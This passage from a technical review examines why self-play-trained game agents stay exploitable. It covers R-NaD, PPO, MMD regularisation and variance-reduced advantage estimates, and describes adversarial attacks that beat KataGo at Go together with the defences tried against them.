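Those figures come from a game with three players, each holding three digits from 1 to 3. The exploiter faced two frozen copies of Solly. A successful bidder wins one unit from each opponent, so an exploiter that won every round by bidding would earn 2 units per round. In a three-player game, an equilibrium doesn't guarantee a player's reward against every opponent, so 0.25 doesn't measure distance from equilibrium as it would with two players.

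*Beyond Reasoning* also reports a test of the two-player version, which is easier to interpret. Solly was roughly level with strong humans but clearly exploitable. Over 1,000 hands, an exploiter won 12 units per 100 hands from Solly, with a standard error of 3, so its average reward was about 0.12 units per hand. Elite human players won only 4 units per 100 hands, and with a standard error of 10 this doesn't show that they were better than Solly.

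How much we should trust the fall from 1.0 to 0.25 depends on how strong the exploiters were. They were deep Q-networks with three hidden layers of 64 units, each trained for one million steps, whereas Solly trained on billions of hands. Each exploiter learned only one seat, which made the task easier, and the results were similar in all three seats. An exploiter with hidden layers four times as large did no better.

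This makes it less likely that the exploiters were too small. But the larger network used the same learning method, so it might have missed the same weaknesses. In the AlphaZero experiments, exploiters looked weak until researchers trained them against a series of increasingly strong opponents. Solly's exploitability could therefore have fallen less than the measurements indicate.

The study doesn't report training reward against a fixed opponent, but its result is still evidence that more self-play can reduce exploitability.

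Solly's algorithm, R-NaD, penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which the algorithm updates from time to time. It has strong theoretical guarantees of convergence to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. These guarantees don't extend to three players, so the improvement in the three-player game is an experimental finding.

Regularisation may well explain why Solly improved while PPO and PQN oscillated, but the evidence doesn't isolate its effect because the games, networks and exploiters all differed. Solly's developers also switched off momentum in the optimiser, which updates the network, to prevent cycling. During play, they removed all actions with a probability below 3% to avoid rare but damaging mistakes.

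Two extensions of R-NaD to three players reached the same long-term score against exploiters, although one got there faster. Both used a regularisation penalty, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without it. Testing that would require training the same network with and without the penalty, preferably in a game small enough to compute an exact best response.

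## Does more training of a single policy help in board games with hidden moves?

Research on Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe comes close to isolating the effect of regularisation. In one study, more training left PPO as exploitable as a policy can be. In a later and much larger study, PPO did as well as any method tested. The most likely explanation for the difference is how strongly each version rewarded random play.

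### PPO with default settings

Sokota and colleagues trained PPO in self-play on 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. They compared it with NFSP, which imitates the average of past best responses, and with their own algorithm, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. They ran each algorithm five times and saved checkpoints after 1 million and 10 million steps. For each checkpoint, they trained a deep Q-network as the exploiter for 10 million steps and then tested it over 2,000 games, half from each seat.

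A win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The table gives the exploiter's average reward and its standard error over the five runs.

| Algorithm | Dark Hex, 1 million steps | Dark Hex, 10 million | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 1 million | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.89 ± 0.06 | 0.90 ± 0.04 |
| NFSP | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.78 ± 0.05 |
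| MMD | 0.34 ± 0.02 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.15 ± 0.01 |

After 10 million steps of PPO in Dark Hex, the exploiters won essentially every game, whether they moved first or second. A program that moves at random scores 0.74 in Dark Hex and 0.78 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where lower is better. A program that always plays the first legal move scores 1.00 in both games, because an exploiter can learn where its hidden pieces are. PPO also scored 1.00, which suggests, but does not prove, that its policies had become nearly deterministic too.

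It's less clear that exploitability rose during training. The 0.85 is only a lower bound, so the earlier checkpoints' true exploitability may already have been close to 1. The later figure can't be an underestimate, because 1 is the maximum. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the change from 0.89 to 0.90 is far smaller than the errors. The safe conclusion is that ten times as much training didn't make PPO harder to exploit, while the other two algorithms improved in both games.

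The algorithms weren't compared on equal terms. Sokota and colleagues tuned MMD's regularisation but ran PPO and NFSP with the default settings of two software libraries, and they think PPO's defaults were probably better than NFSP's. PPO and MMD also played a harder version of the games. They had no information about which moves were legal, and their software replaced any illegal choice with a random legal move and applied a small penalty. Both faced this handicap, so it can't explain the gap between them. MMD was a modification of the same PPO code, so the gap comes mostly from the regularisation and its tuning.

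### Winning matches while losing to exploiters

Sokota and colleagues also played the final policies against one another. In Dark Hex, the results would have given a very different picture of PPO:

| Algorithm | Reward against the first-legal-move program | Reward against random moves | Reward against PPO | Exploiter's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.92 | +0.56 | – | 1.00 |
| NFSP | +0.45 | +0.57 | +0.04 | 0.59 |
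| MMD | +0.66 | +0.66 | +0.13 | 0.20 |

PPO beat the first-legal-move program by the largest margin, but it was the most exploitable of the three. It also beat random play comfortably despite being more exploitable than random play. MMD beat PPO by only 0.13, equivalent to winning about 56% of games, whereas the exploiters won all of their games.

PPO was less consistent in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. It beat random play by 0.28 but lost to the first-legal-move program by an average of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.24 because the five runs varied widely. MMD beat PPO by 0.30 and NFSP by 0.27.

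The results for these two games don't include a training-reward curve, though reward against the current copy would have stayed at zero anyway. Because the matches used only the final checkpoints, they don't show whether PPO was improving against any fixed opponent. The experiment therefore shows that more training doesn't always reduce exploitability, but it can't show that exploitability rises with training reward.

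### Seven thousand runs with exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues argue that researchers have underrated PPO in games like these because they ran it with bad settings. Many researchers believed that ordinary policy-gradient methods couldn't work under imperfect information, so they had little reason to tune them carefully. Rudolph and colleagues hypothesise that such methods, properly tuned, match or beat deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation.

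They tested seven algorithms on four hidden-move board games and a version of Liar's Dice, and measured exact exploitability with their exp-a-spiel package. The experiment had two stages:

1. For each algorithm in each game, they drew 50 combinations of settings at random, mostly by multiplying each default by a power of two between 1/8 and 8. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 5,250 runs.
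2. They took the five best combinations for each algorithm and game and ran each one ten more times with new random seeds, for another 1,750 runs.

The second stage matters because the best of 50 combinations may have ranked first partly by luck. Every run lasted 10 million steps and used a network with three layers of 512 units. The whole experiment took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

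| Algorithm | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and MMD | Ordinary policy gradient | Strongest overall, and roughly level with one another |
| R-NaD | Policy gradient with a changing reference policy | Close to the first group in some cases, usually worse |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Close to the first group in some cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Mostly far behind, but found an equilibrium in classical Dark Hex in some runs |
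| ESCHER | Regret minimisation | Far behind in every game |

PPG (phasic policy gradient) is a variant of PPO with a separate training phase for the network that predicts rewards. PSRO repeatedly trains a best response to a mixture of its earlier policies. Matches between the algorithms produced a similar ranking.

PSRO performed very poorly. In 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex, at least half of the combinations of settings ended with an exploitability of 1. The results got worse when Rudolph and colleagues trained each best response for longer. The best tenth of combinations then reached an exploitability of 0.93 or less, compared with 0.75 or less before. The budget was fixed at 10 million steps, so training each best response for longer meant training fewer of them.

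Neural networks are only part of the difficulty with neural fictitious play, because fictitious play is already slow in these games without them. Rudolph and colleagues also ran an exact version, which stores the full policy and has no learning error. After 512 rounds in 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex, the policy's exploitability was still 0.19, compared with 0.001 for an improved form of counterfactual regret minimisation.

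These results are strong evidence that single-policy training alone does not explain exploitability. PPO, PPG and MMD each trained one network against a current copy of itself and used the final policy. NFSP and PSRO used averages or mixtures of many policies and usually did worse.

MMD did better than the alternatives but was still not close to equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues tested their version of MMD against a trained exploiter, which scored about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex, almost the same as Sokota and colleagues found. Dark Hex has no draws, so a score of 0.20 means that the exploiter wins 60% of its games.

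### How much randomness PPO needs

PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random. The entropy of a policy π in a given situation is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

where the sum runs over the available actions. It is zero for a policy that always picks the same action and highest for one that picks every action equally often. The entropy coefficient sets how much weight the bonus has in the training objective.

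Rudolph and colleagues found the lowest average exploitability with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults they looked up in seven widely used reinforcement learning libraries ranged from 0 to 0.01, so the best values were at least five times as high as the highest default.

This probably explains much of PPO's failure in the earlier study. Sokota and colleagues used the default settings of the RLlib library, which set the entropy coefficient to zero, according to Rudolph and colleagues. But the two studies also differed in their networks, their other settings and whether PPO knew the legal moves, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

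Comparisons between runs within the larger study provide better evidence. Rudolph and colleagues chose each setting independently at random, so runs with high and low entropy coefficients should be similar in other respects on average. The large differences in exploitability are therefore good evidence that the coefficient itself matters. They tested coefficients from 0.00625 to 0.4, a range that includes values near the common default of 0.01 but not zero.

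Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to how far their results extend. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only one algorithm each from the fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation families, although dozens of variants exist. Good settings for the weaker algorithms may lie outside the range they searched. They had predicted the outcome, and one of them, Sokota, helped invent MMD, so they acknowledge that readers should scrutinise how they tuned the competing methods. They published their code and the results of every run to make this possible.

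For the question of whether more training helps, the study's most relevant limitation is that it stopped at 10 million steps. In preliminary experiments, all the algorithms seemed to keep getting less exploitable beyond that point. If this holds up, the lack of progress in PPO's earlier results came from particular settings, not from self-play with PPO in general. The study doesn't compare exploitability with reward against a fixed opponent, so it doesn't show how closely the two move together in a single run.

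### Magnetic mirror descent, term by term

MMD makes it easier to see why a pull towards randomness helps. At each update, it chooses the new policy π that maximises

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one policy is from another. KL(π, ρ) is the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)) over all actions, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. The three terms do the following:

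- E[q(A)] is the average value of the actions that π picks, where q(A) is the value of action A against the current opponent. This term favours whatever wins now.
- α KL(π, ρ) penalises distance from ρ, a reference policy called the magnet. A higher α means a stronger pull. If ρ plays every action equally often, this term has the same effect as an entropy bonus with coefficient α.
- (1/η) KL(π, π_t) penalises distance from the current policy π_t. It limits the size of the update, and a smaller η means a smaller step.

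PPO's limit on the size of each update acts roughly like the third term, but without an entropy bonus, PPO has nothing corresponding to the second. The third term penalizes moving away from the current policy. Because that policy changes with every update, the penalty slows the learner down but doesn't pull it toward any particular policy. Setting α = 0 removes the second term and turns MMD into multiplicative weights, which moves away from equilibrium in games that require mixing.

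The maximum has an exact solution. Each action's new probability is proportional to

[π_t(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

Suppose ρ is uniform and one action is worth 0.1 more than another. If these values stay the same, the policy settles at odds of e^(0.1/α) to one in favour of the better action:

| α | Odds in favour of an action worth 0.1 more |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
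| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | About 22,000 to 1 |

With α = 0.01, a small, temporary advantage for one action is enough to make the policy play it almost every time. With α between 0.05 and 0.2, the policy keeps using both actions. PPO usually rescales its estimates of how good each action is, so the same α won't produce exactly these odds, but the table still shows why a default that looks only slightly low can produce very different behaviour.

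### Turning the spiral inward

In the matching pennies example, where the first player's reward is xy, gradient updates multiplied the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²) every time. MMD has a version that measures distance by squared differences between parameters. With the even mixture as the magnet, its updates in this game are

x → (x + ηy)/(1 + αη), y → (y − ηx)/(1 + αη).

The top of each fraction is the old update. Dividing by 1 + αη pulls both players towards zero, so each update now multiplies the distance from equilibrium by

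√(1 + η²)/(1 + αη).

With η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, this factor is about 0.985. The same starting point as before, (0.2, 0), now gives a very different run:

| Updates | Distance without the magnet | Distance with the magnet | Exploitability with the magnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 60 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
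| 100 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The players still circle the equilibrium because each still reacts to the other. But one trip around now reduces their distance from the equilibrium by about 61%, whereas before, it increased the distance by 37%.

The spiral turns inward only if the strength of the pull, α, is greater than about η/2, or 0.05 in this example, where η is the step size. A weaker pull slows the outward drift without reversing it, so a small entropy bonus in the training objective may not be enough to make self-play converge.

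Sokota and colleagues prove that, in two-player zero-sum games, MMD's last policy converges exponentially fast if η is no larger than α/L², where L measures how sharply the values of one player's actions change when the other player's policy changes. The proof covers games with a single decision for each player, and games with several moves if the algorithm works on the sequence form. It doesn't cover neural networks or the more practical version that updates each information state separately, although that version also converged in their experiments on four small games.

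### The price of regularisation

The magnet in the last example was at the equilibrium, so the pull towards it didn't introduce any error. In most games, the equilibrium isn't an even mixture, and MMD with a fixed magnet converges to a compromise between the equilibrium and the magnet. With a uniform magnet, this compromise is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one.

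The drawback appears in a version of matching pennies where the first player also loses half a point for showing heads and gains half a point for showing tails. The first player's reward is xy − x/2. At equilibrium, the first player still mixes evenly, so x = 0, but the second player shows heads three quarters of the time, so y = 0.5.

MMD settles where each player's incentive to move exactly balances the pull of the magnet:

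αx = y − 0.5 and αy = −x.

With α = 0.2, the solution is x = −0.096 and y = 0.481. The first player shows tails slightly too often, and the second player shows heads slightly too rarely. Neither changes strategy, because moving towards a better reply would increase the penalty by more than the reward. The penalty doesn't apply to an exploiter, which can get an average reward of 0.034 over the two seats. With α = 0.05, the exploiter's average reward falls to 0.007.

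A smaller α therefore gives a less exploitable final policy, but convergence takes longer. The theorem guarantees that a measure of the distance to the solution shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per update. At the largest step size the theorem allows, this factor is 1 + α²/L². Halving α roughly halves the remaining exploitability in the example, but it makes the guaranteed convergence about four times slower.

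One solution is to start with a strong pull and weaken it gradually. In their deep-learning experiments, Sokota and colleagues reduced α in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. α was about 0.16 after 1 million steps and 0.05 after 10 million, which is within the range that later worked best for Rudolph and colleagues.

The other solution is to have the magnet follow the policy slowly. On Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and two other small games, with both approaches, the last policy converged about as well as the average policy from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), or better. CFR+, an improved version of CFR, still performed best. Sokota and colleagues had no proof that either approach converges to the exact equilibrium.

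### R-NaD and Stratego

R-NaD (Regularised Nash Dynamics), the algorithm that trained Solly, moves its reference policy in jumps. It works as follows:

1. Choose a reference policy.
2. Change the rewards so that each player loses something for departing from the reference, and give the same amount to the opponent so that the game remains zero-sum.
3. Train in the changed game until the policy settles.
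4. Make the resulting policy the new reference, and return to the second step.

The changed version of matching pennies shows why updating the magnet removes the error that a fixed magnet leaves. The first reference is the even mixture, which is 0.5 away from the equilibrium. With α = 0.2 and the same squared-distance penalty, the policy settles 0.098 away. When that policy becomes the new reference, the next one settles 0.019 away, and repeating the update brings the distance to 0.004. Each round multiplies the distance by α/√(1 + α²), which is less than one for any α. The pull toward the reference can stay strong because the reference gets closer to the equilibrium.

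R-NaD became known through Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces and hides their ranks from the opponent. DeepMind's program DeepNash used R-NaD to reach the level of human experts in 2022, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026). Fan and Farina describe Ataraxos, a 2025 system that combines self-play with search during the game, as vastly superhuman. Farina helped develop Ataraxos, so this isn't an independent assessment.

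These programs show that self-play can produce very strong play in a game with an enormous amount of hidden information, without a population of separately trained opponents. They provide much less evidence about exploitability. Stratego is far too large to compute an exact best response, and Rudolph and colleagues list no exact exploitability result for DeepNash. Some poker programs beat their peers and then lost heavily to local best response, which is a reason not to treat strong play as a substitute for measuring exploitability.

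Ataraxos is also hard to use as evidence about a single policy, since its search can correct mistakes the network would make alone. According to Fan and Farina, its developers evaluated a version of the network with weights averaged over many updates. Averaging smooths out noise from individual updates, but the guarantee for average policies doesn't cover averaged weights.

R-NaD's success in Stratego also doesn't show that a changing reference works better than a plain entropy bonus. In Rudolph and colleagues' experiments, tuned PPO usually did better than R-NaD, though the games were much smaller than Stratego and the runs were short, at 10 million steps.

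### Does the reference have to move smoothly?

R-NaD's reference becomes outdated between jumps, and a strong pull towards an outdated policy can do harm. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) proposes a running average of past policies as the reference, so that the reference moves a little with every update.

If R-NaD keeps a snapshot as its reference for 200 updates, the reference is about 100 updates old on average but almost 200 just before each reset. A running average that gives 1% of the weight to the newest policy also has an average age of about 100 updates, but its age stays constant. Savcı proves that, for a given average age, a constant age gives the lowest possible peak age. The claim that the peak age causes training to collapse is based on experiments.

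The main test used a small two-player game called the Coin Game, and a run counted as collapsed if a newly trained exploiter earned a positive reward. Training collapsed in 10 of 40 runs when the snapshot was reset every 200 updates, and in none of 40 with the running average. Resetting the snapshot every 100 updates also eliminated the collapses. Across all the settings tested, the collapse rate was 25% for the running average and 32% for snapshots, a difference that chance could explain. Savcı therefore claims only that the running average is easier to set up and that it ties with R-NaD when both use their best settings.

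Savcı also tested four board games in which nothing is hidden. The table gives the win rate of a trained exploiter, so lower numbers are better.

| Game | No reference | Fixed reference | Snapshot, as in R-NaD | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Othello | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Animal Shogi | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 11x11 Hex | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

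Moving references helped a lot in Connect Four and Othello. In Animal Shogi, a small variant of Japanese chess, plain self-play did best, and the exploiter's win rate against it fell steadily as training went on. Plain self-play also beat the regularised policies in direct matches. Savcı's explanation is that plain self-play doesn't cycle in this game, so regularisation has nothing to correct and only weakens play.

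That explanation is plausible, but the exploiters were weak. Several won less than half their games, although a copy of the victim would have won half. Each trained for 400 updates, while the victims in the first three games had trained for 1,000. The falling win rate is therefore weak evidence that the later victims had fewer weaknesses.

The evidence is also limited because the poker experiments measure the average policy, while the paper's main claim is about the last policy. In addition, the fixed-reference version of MMD was a weak point of comparison because it did unusually badly, scoring 0.55 in Leduc poker. Savcı's poker scores appear to be NashConv, so 0.55 would correspond to an exploitability of about 0.28. Sokota and colleagues' MMD got down to about 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, after they had weakened the pull toward the magnet or moved the magnet.

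The proof of convergence applies only when training starts near an equilibrium, and Savcı found that in some larger games a strong pull made learning stop too early. The paper is the work of one independent researcher, and its results need replication. It gives reasonable support for checking how outdated a reference gets, but little reason to prefer a running average to a well-tuned snapshot.

### Noise that doesn't fade

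Fan and Farina's own contribution concerns a different weakness of PPO. To decide which actions to encourage, PPO estimates each action's advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same position. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), adds up the changes in how well the game is going after each move, from that action onward.

Some of these surprises come from later moves being chosen at random. Suppose the first player in matching pennies shows heads and the second player, without seeing it, mixes evenly. Showing heads has an advantage of zero. But if GAE gives later surprises full weight, its estimate is the game's result, +1 or −1. The estimates average to zero, but each one is off by 1, even if the network predicts the value of every position perfectly.

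In a task with no opponent, this noise tends to fade as the policy becomes more deterministic. In self-play it remains, because an equilibrium policy often has to keep randomising. The entropy bonus that makes PPO less exploitable can therefore also make its training signal noisier.

Fan and Farina replace GAE with an estimator called Q-boosting. During training, a second network receives the full game state, including hidden information that the policy never gets, and predicts the value of every possible move. For each later move, the estimator compares what follows with the value predicted for the move played. If the predictions are perfect, the random choice of later moves adds no noise, and in the matching pennies example the estimate is exactly zero. Fan and Farina call PPO with this change VRPO, for variance-reduced policy optimisation.

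VRPO was tested on 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex, Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Liar's Dice, with five runs per method and exploitability computed exactly. In all three games, its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of MMD, PPG and two versions of PPO, and it used about 5% more computation. This is stronger evidence than a comparison based on trained exploiters because the result was consistent across games and the measurements were exact.

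It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from Q-boosting. Fan and Farina call the competing methods "tuned" but also say that they used a software library's defaults for settings specific to each algorithm, so VRPO may have had an advantage in tuning. But the competing methods did better than they had in Rudolph and colleagues' study, so they weren't obviously weak. They also had a newer type of network and longer training. Each run lasted about 4.1 million games, and a game of Dark Hex or Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe takes at least five moves, so the runs were at least twice as long as Rudolph and colleagues' 10 million steps.

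Fan and Farina also report results from larger games. VRPO beat the previous best program at Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game, and won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the poker program Slumbot. Fan and Farina don't consider the poker result decisive, and neither win is strong evidence of how exploitable VRPO is.

VRPO still relies on regularisation towards uniform play. The weight of this term in the training objective falls from 0.1 to 0.05 by the end of the board-game runs. Less noisy estimates reduced exploitability further when this regularisation was already strong, but these results give no reason to think that such estimates could replace it.

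## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to weak attackers?

In Go, both players see the whole board, so a policy doesn't have to randomise to avoid being exploited. White receives points for moving second, usually with an extra half point that rules out draws. One player can therefore force a win by always picking the right move.

No existing Go program plays perfectly, and a perfect opponent would probably beat any of them almost every time. How much compute it takes to find a way to beat a program is therefore a more useful measure than whether the program can be beaten. Repeating a program's entire training would produce an equal opponent, which would win half the games. An attacker that wins far more than half with a fraction of that compute must be exploiting a specific weakness.

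A better explanation than cycling for the failures in Go is that self-play produces only some kinds of position, and the network evaluates many of the others incorrectly. Self-play can cycle even in games without hidden information, but cycling alone doesn't explain these failures because Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, doesn't force a policy to lose one strength when it gains another. A program could learn to save one type of group and play the same moves as before everywhere else.

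### Training an attacker against KataGo

KataGo, created by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. It learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does, with a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits.

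The attacker could run a frozen copy of KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Its own network started with random weights and was much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40. The training resembled the AlphaZero experiments described earlier, with a search that uses the victim's own policy and a series of increasingly strong opponents. The first opponent was an early KataGo checkpoint that didn't search. Each time the attacker won more than half its games, it moved on to a later checkpoint. Once the attacker could beat the latest network, KataGo used more and more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

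When the attacker searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies using only KataGo's network, without simulating KataGo's search. This made the predictions less accurate, but simulating the full search at every reply would have multiplied the computation by the number of visits in each of KataGo's searches.

The first attacker trained in this way exploited KataGo's tendency to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed when its network showed a large lead, even though the attacker would win under the computer scoring rules. The attacker used only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo to prevent these early passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

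They repeated the training against the patched program and got a much stronger attacker. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of their estimate for training KataGo. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the full version of a follow-up study, puts the share at 10% because it uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

### How often the attacker won

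The second attacker also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

If the attacker played both colours equally often, the second row implies that KataGo's exploitability is about 0.95 or more, out of a maximum of 1. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but in the last row the attacker still clearly won more than half its games, even allowing for the standard error of about 6 percentage points. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

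The attacker plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. The attacker then played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games it still predicted its opponents' replies with KataGo's network, which may have made it play worse. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human opponents would have helped much, because their attackers often do poorly even against a different KataGo checkpoint.

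These results are strong evidence that playing well in ordinary games doesn't imply low exploitability. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. Even if such cycles are most common at middling skill, this one includes a superhuman program.

### The ring of stones

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. The attack exploits KataGo's misjudgement of groups that form a closed ring. Wang and colleagues call these "cyclic" groups, which has nothing to do with cycles among policies. A typical game goes like this:

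1. The attacker places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones connect into a ring.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so the program plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberty and captures the whole group, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the stones inside it. Wang and colleagues thought that in one game they analysed, even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

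Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, the information travels all the way around, and the network counts the same liberties again without detecting the repetition. It then evaluates a group with very few liberties as if it had many.

There is good evidence that the ring shape matters, though nobody has proved it. Wang and colleagues took positions containing a ring and changed one or two stones to break it. The changes barely affected the score, the best next move or which groups were safe, but many KataGo checkpoints evaluated the altered positions very differently.

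Search doesn't reliably correct the error because it uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. To correct the error, it has to look far enough ahead to reach the capture. The attacker also learned to set traps that are harder to detect. In 25 wins by an earlier version of the attacker, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 wins by the final version against KataGo with 10 million visits, it came an average of 8.4 moves before.

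### Why self-play leaves the error in place

Large rings are very rare in normal play, so self-play provides few examples. Both players also use the same network, so if it wrongly rates a ring as safe, the opponent has little reason to attack and the mistake goes unpunished.

KataGo probably never learned to evaluate these rings properly, because its training provided so little reward for doing so. This differs from the forgetting described earlier, where a policy loses a defence it once had.

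KataGo's misjudgment of the passing trick did not come from a limit on what networks can learn, since the attacker's much smaller network judged the same games accurately. In 250 games, the attacker's network predicted a 98.6% win rate on its second-to-last move, and the attacker won 98.8%. KataGo's network estimated its own chance of winning those games at over 99.5% after its final move. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo was so wrong because these games looked very different from its self-play games. The attacker had trained on such games, so its accuracy supports this explanation.

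### Three defences

If the only problem were positions missing from training, adding them should fix it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this, and also tried a different type of network from KataGo's. The table shows how well attackers did against each defended program, before and after adapting to it. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues.

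| Defended program | Win rate of an existing attacker | Win rate of an adapted attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 0% at 1,600 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on attack positions | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits |
| Program with a vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

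In each row, the defended program searched at least as much against the adapted attacker as against the existing one, so less search can't explain the adapted attacker's higher win rates.

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The training stopped the original attacker, but a year later Tseng and colleagues trained a new version of the ring attack that beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits.

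They also found a "gift" attack, which didn't use a ring. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and training it took 6% of the compute used to train that network. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in a place where KataGo then needs to take one back. The rules forbid taking it back because that would repeat an earlier board position, so the attacker can revive a dead group. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

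Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3%, at the same amounts of search. But Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to adapt an older ring attacker. The adapted attacker won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits.

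That was the newest network they attacked. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks the same month, so these results don't show how vulnerable its current versions are.

Tseng and colleagues also automated repeated rounds of attack and defence. In each round, KataGo trained against a frozen attacker in 18% of its games and played itself in the rest. A new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could reliably beat all the attackers it had trained against, given enough search.

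The ninth attacker, which KataGo hadn't trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It used 26% as much compute as the defended program. All nine attackers used rings but differed in the size, position and shape of the stones inside. A person who knew how to stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo kept failing against new variations.

The defence made attacks harder to find. Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers that had never faced the intermediate versions of the program. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only about 4% and 5% at 4,096. The defence also seems to have weakened the program somewhat in ordinary play, because the original KataGo won 66% of games against the defended version when both had 4,096 visits.

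The amount of compute required was another obstacle. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the nine rounds used 282 GPU-days to train the defender and 5,114 to train the attackers. Finding enough attacks to cover all the variations takes much more compute than training a defence against a known attack.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. A vision transformer can directly combine information from distant parts of the board, so Tseng and colleagues built a new program around one and trained it from scratch through self-play.

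*Adversarial policies in Go*, the research website, describes this program as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The program won two of three games against professionals. But an adapted ring attacker beat it in 78% of games even at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

Training the adapted attacker took more than four times as much compute as training the vision transformer, counting the training of the original attacker, so this was not a low-compute attack. The result does show that the weakness can occur without convolutional networks.

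Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because playing an identical opponent may discourage exploration. That is plausible, but they didn't test a network trained any other way, and they acknowledge that the cause could be deep learning more generally. Rings are also rare in ordinary human games, so a program trained on those games might have the same weakness.

The defences suggest that poor coverage of positions is only part of the problem. KataGo learned to handle the attacks it trained on, so coverage matters. But it also failed to generalise, because even after many examples it didn't learn a general rule about rings.

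### Did KataGo become easier to exploit as it trained?

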